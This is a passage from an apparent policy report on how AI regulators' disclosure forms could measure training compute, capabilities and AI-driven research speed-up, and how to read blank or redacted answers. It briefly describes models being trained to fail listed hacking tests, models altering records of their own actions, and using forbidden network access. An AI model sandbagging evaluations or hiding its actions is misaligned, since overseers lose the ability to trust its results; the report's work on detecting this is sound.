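| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Private synthetic data | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Merged-in model | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
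| Distillation parent | – | – | 15.0 |
| Failed experiments | – | – | 3.0 |
| Reward models | – | – | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **8.5** | **11.5** | **30.0** |

The American threshold is at 10 on this scale. The model falls below it on the narrow reading but would be above it under the Commission's rules. The parent accounts for half of the largest total. A developer could train such a parent, keep it for internal use and sell only the smaller model. The parent would be a frontier model under SB 53, but on the narrow reading the smaller model would not, however much it had learned from the parent.

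The computing used for a safety test need not count, but it can change category if the developer later trains the model on transcripts of the test, because it has then helped to improve the model. The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life and expects the provider to keep tracking the total. Providers estimate the total before the main training run begins and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. In the notice, they give the figure to two significant digits and explain how they reached it. Developers do not report a compute figure to California or New York.

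### When better models need less computing

A compute figure's meaning can also drift while every rule stays the same. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The figures include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, which cites a later clarification on Twitter.

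If so, most of this year's Claude models are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would not have to give California a transparency report when it released one of them, or an incident report if one caused a death. McCandlish also blamed the threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside the law. But he acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know how much computing other developers use, so his claim is an inference as it applies to OpenAI's models.

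Outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series began with a run of about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit numbers. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov revised three assumptions, including the number format and the utilisation, and halved the hardware estimate. A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. A few of the largest models may still use that much. But a regulator that relied on outside estimates could be wrong about a model's compute by a factor of three or more, and so misjudge which models its law covers.

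In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that Europe's 10^25 threshold dated from 2023 and expected tens of models to pass it within months. So the European law is catching more and more models, while California's may be missing some of the strongest.

Officials can be slow to update a threshold. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of this power among amendments made to address opponents' concerns. The only remaining mechanism is the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*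 (2026), but Bertuzzi found that by April it had not committed to an update.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers base their self-imposed limits on a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning. If developers made most of their progress in that stage, a given loss would also come to correspond to a different level of capability.

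### Older records that changed their meaning

Changing a definition can make figures from different years incomparable, as happened with American injury records. From January 2002, employers no longer had to record minor work-related illnesses, or injuries that restricted someone's work only on the day they happened. The official rate fell from 5.7 cases per 100 full-time workers in 2001 to 5.3 in 2002, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics warned readers not to compare the two. Other changes pushed figures up, including a switch from working days to calendar days in counting lost time. A worker hurt on a Friday who came back on Wednesday now counted as losing four days instead of two.

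Reported workplace injuries and illnesses in the US fell by 35.8 percent from 1992 to 2003. Friedman and Forst (2007), in *The Impact of OSHA Recordkeeping Regulation Changes on Occupational Injury and Illness Trends in the US*, attributed 83 percent of that fall to changes in the record-keeping rules, which leaves about 6 percentage points for safer work and everything else. Their method looks for breaks in the trend when the rules changed, so it could also pick up the effects of other events at those times, such as the 2001 recession.

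Factories can also drop out of a record without any change in the rules, as Claude models now seem to have done. A factory must report a chemical to the Toxics Release Inventory only if it handles more than a set quantity. Suppose the threshold for a solvent is 10,000 pounds, and a plant uses 10,400 pounds and releases 3,000 into the air. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 2,900. Its releases fell about 3 percent, but the record shows a fall of 100 percent because the plant no longer has to report. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* that reporting thresholds could account for up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in toxic releases in Massachusetts.

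The inventory's thresholds have changed as well. Congress lowered the one for manufacturers over three years, from 75,000 pounds to 50,000 and then 25,000, and the EPA cut the threshold for lead to 100 pounds in 2001. Each cut added plants that had already been releasing the chemicals. The EPA therefore publishes trends for "core" chemicals, whose reporting requirements have stayed the same.

The rules for the crash reports that Cruise had to file have since changed too. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. It also stopped requiring reports of crashes involving driverless cars if the damage was $1,000 or less and nobody was hurt. An operator with 100 crashes a month, 40 of them of this kind, would go from 100 reports to 60 without driving any more safely. Anyone comparing 2024 with 2026 would have to remove these crashes from the earlier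 figures, which is possible only if the old reports recorded the cost of the damage.

### The survey that never began

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule under an executive order that President Biden had signed the year before. Companies would have told the bureau every quarter whether they were training, or planned within six months to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The bureau would then have sent them questions about topics such as security and safety testing, and they would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau had run a pilot survey earlier that year and expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies.

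The rule would also have covered companies with very large computing clusters, even if they trained no large model. That would have helped officials check the training figures, because a company's chips limit how much training it can do. But the cluster threshold was 10^20 operations a second, and whether a cluster reached it could also depend on the number format. A cluster of 60,000 H100s can do about 0.6 × 10^20 operations a second in 16-bit numbers, which is under the threshold, and about 1.2 × 10^20 in 8-bit numbers, which is over it.

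President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule, and the quarterly survey never began. Four or five quarters of answers would have shown how companies estimated their figures and how those figures shifted as training methods changed. Legislators now debating whether to lower the threshold have McCandlish's statement and outsiders' guesses instead.

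### Checks on a declared figure

Each kind of record can confirm only part of a compute figure. The example developer used 50,000 chips for 2,160 hours, or 108 million chip-hours. If it rented the chips, the cloud provider's bill shows the chip-hours, and at $2 per chip-hour it would total $216 million. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' peak speed gives a ceiling of 3.85 × 10^26 operations, but the bill doesn't show how close the run came to that ceiling.

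Computing bills are most useful for showing that a firm has not crossed a compute threshold. An H100 cluster running at full speed in 16-bit numbers needs 28 million chip-hours to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer that used fewer cannot have crossed it. At 35 percent utilisation, the cluster would need 80 million. A regulator could rule out many small firms from their bills alone, though it would need a lower chip-hour cut-off for faster chips.

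A developer that owns its data centre has no such bill, but the chip maker or its distributor knows how many chips the firm bought. Purchases set a looser ceiling because they don't show how long the chips ran, and the firm may have rented more. Electricity readings can provide another check. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the example run would draw 70 megawatts, or about 150 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. A meter reading of 15 gigawatt-hours would mean that the run was much smaller than declared, or that most of it happened elsewhere. But a meter can't separate the electricity used for training from that used to serve customers, and it would hardly distinguish 25 percent utilisation from 35 percent.

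An auditor can settle a close case only with the developer's run logs. Training software usually records the number of steps and the tokens in each, and the saved model shows the number of parameters. An auditor who finds 2 million steps of 20 million tokens can calculate that the firm trained on 40 trillion tokens and apply the architecture formula. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to reconstruct because much of it goes into practice attempts, which take about two operations per parameter for each token instead of six. The log would need to record those attempts separately from the updates.

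A firm could leave a whole run out of its logs, but the logs would then fall short of the outside records. If the bill shows 108 million chip-hours and the logs account for 70 million, the firm has to explain the other 38 million. Some of them may have gone to customers or experiments, and the auditor could check this by reading a sample of those jobs. Cloud companies sometimes invest in the developers they supply, so a regulator should have the power to demand bills directly from them.

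### Putting the duty on the developer

If compute becomes less and less informative about a model, a law could instead cover everything a large developer builds. SB 53 does this only in part. It requires frontier developers to report incidents involving their frontier models, but only encourages them to report incidents involving their other models.

New York's March 2026 amendment replaced the original compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster. Revenue is a practical test because accountants already measure it under shared rules, and a new training method does not change how they do so. The test would also cover a distilled model whenever it covered the model's owner.

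Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however. At $2 a chip-hour and 35 percent utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $160 million in chip time, which a start-up could pay from investors' money before it had any customers. A law that used revenue alone would miss that start-up but burden a large retailer that had trained a modest chatbot.

Anthropic's proposal combines the two tests. According to IT之家, it has recommended since June a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers' models. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. Sacks objects that a 10^25 cutoff could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. His objection is strong if the threshold applies to everyone, since a run of that size would cost only about $16 million in chip time, but much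 weaker if it applies only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue.

California's November recommendations go further and call for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, according to the Governor's office. Its summary does not say how the state would decide which companies count as AI companies.

Other proposals would make company-wide compute figures more important. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a limit on the percentage of a developer's computing that goes to research and development. The regulator would no longer have to decide which run belongs to which model, but it would have to decide what counts as research. If customers' conversations later become training data, the firm could classify the computing that produced them as either serving customers or research. A firm facing the limit would probably report less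 of its computing as research.

Putting the duty on the developer works better for incident reports, because an escaped model's victims are harmed no matter how much compute its training took. A compute threshold is still useful for covering firms with little revenue and for alerting officials to a model before anyone has tested it.

### A form that officials can recalculate

To keep compute figures comparable as training changes, a disclosure form could have a separate line for each component, from the original run to the reward models in the invented example. Officials could then calculate 8.5, 11.5 or 30 from the same answers, and apply next year's definition to this year's models. The team that did each piece of work would fill in its line, which should reduce errors such as leaving out the fine-tuning.

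Every line of the disclosure should state the method, the utilisation, the number format, and the lowest and highest plausible values. A firm that declares 0.96 × 10^26 operations, with a range of 0.8 to 1.35 × 10^26, shows the regulator that it may be over the threshold, which a bare "below threshold" would hide. Even specialists cannot always tell which side of a threshold a model is on. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above 10^23 operations, the Commission's rough mark for a general-purpose model, and 126 more that might be. The law could treat a firm as covered if its range crossed the threshold, which would give the firm a reason to measure more carefully.

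The components would be valuable to rivals, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even a rough figure was a competitive disadvantage, so firms should give them to the regulator in confidence. New York could add them to its disclosure statement by regulation. DIGIT can already fine a firm $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information there. That is at most $365,000 a year, a small sum for a large developer, but the fine would apply to an uncorrected false compute figure.

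Each answer should also state which version of the definition the firm used, because definitions can change even during drafting. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission raised its compute threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 between the draft and final guidelines. A file that records only "above threshold" becomes hard to interpret after a few such changes.

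When a definition changes, firms should report under both the old and new ones for a period, perhaps two years. Suppose the old definition covers 12 models in 2027 and the new one covers 20. If the new definition covers 21 in 2028, readers can see that the real increase was one model, whereas a sudden switch would have suggested nine. Reporting under both takes little extra work if firms already declare the components, because the regulator can calculate both figures. It would work less well for a change like coarser number formats, which alters how much each operation contributes to training. In that case, firms would have to keep the original run logs so that someone could recount the operations later.

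## Can a form capture what a model can do?

The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its abilities, so California, New York and the European Union also require developers to describe what their models can do. Capability is harder to report than an injury or a quantity because developers can't look it up in their records. They have to run tests, and the results depend on how they run them.

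Suppose a model breaks into a simulated computer on 5 percent of its attempts. A team that lets it try once will probably record a failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent, in ten attempts and 92 percent in fifty. Two teams could therefore honestly give opposite answers about whether the model can break in. The fifty-attempt test is closer to what a criminal with time to spare could do.

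A model with a command line and security software will usually solve more tasks than one that can only write text. Engineers might spend an afternoon or two months on elicitation, which means improving the model's instructions and supporting software. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so customers may get a different version from the one the safety team tested. Even an unchanged model can score higher a year later, once people have built better tools for it.

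### Who chooses the tests

California and New York leave these choices to the firm. Each large developer writes a framework that sets out the thresholds at which it thinks a capability could contribute to a catastrophe, and how it will test whether a model reaches them. When it releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its assessments.

The best argument for this design is that developers know their models better than officials do, and can report dangers that nobody thought to put on a form. Anthropic publishes long risk reports under its own safety policy. In August 2026 it disclosed that filters meant to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon had been off for some of its traffic for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) covers the lapse. No state form has a question about lapses in a developer's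 filters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of these reports at first, but came to think that they revealed a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, assuming the company is not silently leaving out the worst.

Other developers say much less. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon answers both of the company's thresholds for automated machine-learning research with "CCL not reached", according to FutureSearch (2026). Google sets its own definition of a CCL, or "critical capability level", so the answer can't be compared with Anthropic's. Firms can also change their thresholds. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research, adopted since its previous report. California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and explain the change. Readers can then see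 that the threshold moved, but they still can't compare the two reports.

The European Code of Practice specifies more of the questions. Signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report that describes the tests, the scoring, the elicitation, and how the model's results compare with those of other versions and, where possible, with people's. The report must also include a few randomly chosen samples of what the model did in each test. Officials can therefore see when a company has said nothing about elicitation, and they can compare companies' answers.

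METR's work shows that developers can answer set questions. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", and METR reported in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made its evaluators more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a questionnaire, an interview and Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise.

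The European Code still lets each company choose most of its tests and set its own risk levels. It standardises how companies describe their tests more than the tests themselves. A company could fill in every heading and still understate what its model can do by picking tests the model was likely to fail.

### What the internal-use summary leaves out

California requires developers to publish a summary only when they release a model. Anthropic's August report mentioned an internal model, "Model 2", that The Next Web says the company has no plans to release. For unreleased models, California relies on the internal-use summary.

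That summary has to cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make, and SB 53 does not require a list of models. If a developer's staff use three unreleased models and the company has assessed only the weakest, its summary can describe that assessment accurately without mentioning the other two. A stronger model could also be adopted and replaced between two summaries.

The statute also leaves the choice of topic open. Its list of catastrophic risks covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious crimes or cyberattacks without supervision, or evade control. A developer could reasonably conclude that AI speeding up its own research is not on the list.

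Officials could ask for a short table before the summary, covering every model that more than 100 employees can use:

| Model | Staff access began | Last risk assessment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 January | 5 January | Low risk |
| B | 2 March | None | – |
| C | 20 March | None | – |

Under the present rule, California might learn only what is in the first row. The access date is particularly useful because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones and so shows how long a model has been helping to build its successor.

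### How METR checked Anthropic's claim

The clearest test so far of a capability disclosure concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Developers watch this closely because models that help build better models could speed up AI progress beyond what people can oversee. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI-driven progress at about twice the normal pace.

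A firm that writes its own disclosure also chooses the evidence. Anthropic's earlier risk assessment, its February report, relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

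The public sentence may well have been true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July, the report's cut-off date, posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the researchers concerned, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. But factors of 1.2 and 1.97 are both "not yet" two, and a reader would worry much less about the first. If officials had asked for a central estimate and a range, Anthropic could not have answered truthfully without revealing the difference.

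METR also made its own estimate, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

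The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

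METR judged from all its evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Readers can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The case is therefore strong evidence that a public summary can be less informative than the firm's private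 one, but weaker evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research.

A form that simply asked "How much does AI speed up your research?" could have drawn very different true answers from the same company:

| What "speed up" might mean | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Staff's own estimate of how much faster they work with the best internal model | About 12 times |
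| Pace at which models improve on well-specified tasks | About 2 times |

The code figure covers the second quarter, and Kwa (2026) warns that coding is only part of a researcher's job. The staff figure comes from informal polls on Slack, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the large numbers and the small one may be consistent. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If growth in compute did not speed up, algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Researchers need both computing for experiments and their own time, so in Cotra's simple model their labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find,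 which raises the figure to perhaps ten. These numbers are rough, but a company that answered 12 and one that answered 2 might be reporting the same thing.

### "Observe or expect"

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. The answer an official received would therefore have depended on whether they asked about each model or about the company.

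Anthropic's policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling in its pace of progress. The doubling is measured against both the fastest extended progress it made before AI contributed much and the pace it would expect without AI. It must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Cotra read the same policy and METR's public findings and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

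Anthropic has a good reason to count expectations. In its filing, it describes much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is over, and any precaution comes late. In earlier drafts for investors, Anthropic warned on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added on 2 November that this had already happened.

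The trouble is that a "yes" covers two quite different findings. Outsiders with access can check an observation against data, but a forecast is hard to check when the company files it. Zinner notes that Anthropic's filing does not name the future models, the acceleration expected from them or the date. Officials could ask for the observation and the forecast separately:

1. How many times faster did your models improve in the past 12 months than in your baseline period? Give a central estimate, a range and the baseline dates.
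2. Which models, including unreleased ones, did you use to calculate this?
3. What share of the increase do you attribute to AI?
4. What figure do you expect for the next 12 months, and which evidence is that based on?

A year later, officials could compare the forecast in the fourth answer with the figure in the new first answer. A developer that repeatedly forecast 1.5 and then reported 2.5 would have to explain the difference.

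The second question matters because the result depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The third prevents confusion about how much of the increase AI caused. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. A company could then answer "no" if asked whether AI had doubled its pace, but "nearly" if asked whether its pace had doubled with AI's help.

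### Making a question about cyber risk repeatable

A legislature might write a question such as "Does the model materially increase cyber risk?" Developers already make similar judgements. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after it crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). But OpenAI defined "critical" for itself, and two teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it "materially" increases risk without either making a mistake.

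The question combines a capability, a comparison and a judgement about importance. A developer can measure the capability and make the comparison, and the regulator can then judge importance by the same standard for every firm. The items below cover what another team would need to repeat the test, and their answers are invented.

| Item | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Which saved version did you test, and when? | Version 7, on 3 March 2027 |
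| Which tasks did you use? | The state's set of 160 simulated networks |
| What counted as success? | The model read a protected file without human help |
| Which tools did the model have? | Command line and scanning software, no internet |
| What was the limit for each attempt? | 8 hours and $200 of computing |
| How many attempts did it have at each task? | 10 |
| Were its filters and trained refusals switched off? | Yes |
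| How many hours did staff spend on elicitation? | 120 |
| How many tasks did it solve at the first attempt? | 48 |
| How many did it solve at least once? | 72 |
| How many did your previous model solve at the first attempt, under the same conditions? | 24 |
| How many did the best freely downloadable model solve? | 20 |
| Did any of the tasks appear in the training data? | None found in a text search |
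| How does the released version differ from this one? | Filters on, internet access, three more weeks of training |

The downloadable model is the reference point for judging an "increase." If criminals can already download a model that solves as many tasks as the new one, releasing the new one adds less danger.

The number of tasks determines whether the comparison means much. If two models solve shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of *n* tasks, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is roughly

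1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

Here the new model solved 30 percent of the tasks at the first attempt and the old one solved 15 percent, a difference of 15 points with a margin of error of about 9. With only 40 tasks, the margin would be 18 points, and another team could easily find no improvement. Comparing the two models task by task would usually narrow the margin, since both tried the same tasks.

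The final item is the easiest for a developer to neglect. In the example, the filters make the released version safer than the tested one, while internet access and further training may make it more dangerous. The form could ask whether each difference probably makes the model safer or more dangerous. Whenever the released version has new tools or more training, the form could also require the developer to repeat 40 of the tasks, chosen at random, which is enough to detect a large change but not a small one.

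A regulator could then give the saved version to an outside team and have it fill in the same table. If the model solved 45 percent of the tasks for that team and the developer had reported 30 percent, the most likely explanation would be better elicitation, and comparing the hours and tools would help confirm this. It is therefore safer to read a developer's score as a minimum. Even a reliable score measures only capability, and the risk also depends on who can use the model and how well potential targets defend themselves, which a developer is poorly placed to report.

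New York's DIGIT could add items like these by regulation. California would probably need to amend SB 53, which sets out what a developer's summaries must contain.

### When the tests go out of date

Developers can fairly object that models outgrow fixed tests. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests for automated research had already saturated, meaning its models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. If last year's model solved 152 of the 160 networks, this year's can gain at most 5 percentage points, however much better it is. A fixed set would then show progress slowing at the time when progress mattered most.

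Developers may also train their models on the test, deliberately or by practising on very similar tasks, which would raise the score without a matching rise in the model's ability to attack a real network. On a safety form, developers may instead want a low score, since a high score on a hacking test suggests the model is dangerous. A developer could train a model to fail the listed tasks while leaving its other hacking skills intact.

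Officials could deal with both problems by replacing half the tasks each year and keeping the new ones secret until the test. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of the reused tasks and 40 percent of the fresh ones. The fresh tasks might be harder, so the evaluators should also try both halves on an older saved model, trained before any of the tasks existed. If it solves 30 percent of each, the halves are about equally hard, and the gap suggests that the newer model had practised on the reused tasks. A model trained to fail would instead do worse on the tasks its developer had seen.

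Officials should assume that each task stays secret for only one use, because the developer may have a transcript once a model has attempted it on the developer's own computers. Writing 80 new tasks a year at 40 hours each would take 3,200 hours, a little under a year's work for two people. A state could afford that, especially if it shared the work with other states and the European Union.

The reused half also lets officials compare two years' models on the tasks that both attempted. They should replace a set before it saturates, for example when any model solves 80 percent of it. Officials could also retire old benchmarks by using a composite like the Epoch index, which adjusts for how hard each benchmark is. But METR's estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 show how much the result can depend on that adjustment, so a regulator that used a composite should publish the calculation and keep the raw scores.

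New tasks don't help with a danger that nobody has thought to test, so officials still need written accounts from developers in their own words. A form could include one open item: "Describe any test result or failed safeguard since your last filing that changed your view of this model's risks." Anthropic's eleven months without filters would belong there, and no list of hacking tasks would have revealed them.

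## How should blank and redacted answers be read?

A developer can leave an open-ended question blank or redact an awkward paragraph from its published report. Officials who ignore these gaps, or read them as "no", may make the industry look safer than it is.

### Why firms leave boxes empty

Suppose a form asks "How many times this quarter did a model use a network that its settings ruled out?", and four developers leave the box empty for different reasons. An official who sees only the forms can't tell these reasons apart. Alder never logged its models' network use, so it has no number. Birch has a number, but the events happened on an outside evaluator's systems under a confidentiality agreement, and nobody at Birch will authorise releasing the number. Cedar had no model running that quarter and assumed the question was meant for other firms. Dogwood counted 11 cases but left the box empty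 because it fears a lawsuit.

Birch's problem is realistic. Martinez (2025) notes that developers often license proprietary information from the outside parties that help them build and evaluate models, usually under agreements that restrict disclosure. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a company that builds a model for the military might lawfully leave out part of an incident report.

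In *A Cognitive Appraisal Methodology for Establishment Survey Questionnaires*, a US Census Bureau paper, O'Brien writes that businesses are most likely to leave survey questions blank when they are difficult or intrusive. Fewer businesses return surveys made up mostly of such questions. O'Brien lists features of questions that force staff to consult several colleagues or databases, including specialist vocabulary, complex estimates, old records and commercially sensitive data. A question about AI incidents could easily have all of these features.

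One survey, for example, asked lenders how a mortgage was insured but gave no reference date. Insurance often ends once the borrower owns about a fifth of the home, so the answer depends on the date. Lenders' older records are also often harder to reach than current ones. O'Brien adds that staff without the authority to obtain data may simply guess, so a form with few blanks is not necessarily more accurate. The paper relies on expert review of question wording, so it shows where blanks are likely but does not count them.

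### The argument that silence reveals bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that a firm gains little by hiding private information about its quality. Suppose ten developers have safety scores from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), and customers who see no scores treat every developer as average, at 5.5. Developers 6 to 10 gain by publishing. Customers then know that the silent firms average 3, so developers 4 and 5 publish too. The average of the remaining three falls to 2, and developer 3 publishes. Developer 2 follows, because customers would otherwise rate it at 1.5. Only developer 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can infer its score from its silence.

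The argument assumes that every developer has a score and that customers know this. Otherwise, a silent firm could pass for one that never ran the test. Firms must also be unable to lie, and publishing must cost them nothing. Customers must notice the silence and draw the right conclusion from it.

Safety disclosures meet few of these conditions. Developers choose most of their own tests, so an official can't be sure that a result exists, and an answer may reveal a trade secret to a rival or give a plaintiff evidence. Suppose publishing hurts each developer as much as losing slightly more than two rating points. Developers 6 to 10 still publish, but the other five stay silent and customers rate them all at 3. Developer 5 would be rated 5 if it published, but the harm would leave it just below 3, so it stays silent. Customers therefore can't tell a mediocre firm with a valuable secret from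 a dangerous one.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game where senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

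Receivers who trust silent senders too much reward them for hiding bad grades. Suppose grades from 1 to 5 are equally likely and senders hide every 1 and 2. The best guess about a silent sender is then 1.5. A receiver who guesses 2.5 overrates a sender with a 1 by 1.5 points and a sender with a 2 by half a point.

Laboratory players have much less at stake than developers or regulators, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But officials seldom learn what a blank concealed, and the receivers did badly under that same condition. A column on the economics site VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers understand what a firm's silence may mean. A regulator could do this for its own staff by investigating a small random sample of blanks each year and publishing what firms had withheld.

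### The range a blank leaves open

Suppose ten developers are asked, "Did any model alter a record of its own actions this year?" One says yes, six say no and three leave it blank. If the seven answers are true, the share of developers that had such an incident is between 1 in 10, if none of the other three had one, and 4 in 10, if all of them did. More generally, if *y* of *N* firms say yes, *m* leave the item blank and the answers given are true, the true share lies between *y*/*N* and (*y* + *m*)/*N*.

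The range from 10 to 40 percent is 30 points wide because 30 percent of the firms left the item blank. A survey of 100 firms with the same proportion of blanks would have just as wide a range.

Analysts often fill a gap with the average of the answers they have. Here one of the seven firms that answered said yes, so they would estimate that 14 percent of all ten firms had an incident. That estimate is reasonable if the other three overlooked the box, but too low if firms with something to hide are more likely to skip the question.

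| Silent firms that had an incident | True share | Silent among firms with an incident | Silent among firms without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 of 1 | 3 of 9 |
| 1 | 20% | 1 of 2 | 2 of 8 |
| 2 | 30% | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 |
| 3 | 40% | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

If firms with an incident were only twice as likely as the others to stay silent, the true share would be 20 percent rather than the estimated 14 percent. If all three silent firms had an incident, the estimate would be little more than a third of the true share.

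Blanks also obscure trends. Suppose that the next year two firms say yes, seven say no and one leaves the item blank, so the true share is between 20 and 30 percent. Twice as many firms have said yes as the year before, but the true share could have fallen from 40 percent to 20. An official who publishes both ranges avoids announcing a rise that may not have happened. If two more firms had been required to file in the first year and had not, the range for that year would be 8 to 50 percent.

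### What AI developers leave out

If Grossman and Milgrom's conditions held, AI companies would voluntarily disclose almost everything. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024.

The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the index. Only nine items stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the revised items set a higher standard. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

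| Item | Companies that disclosed it, of 13 |
|---|---|
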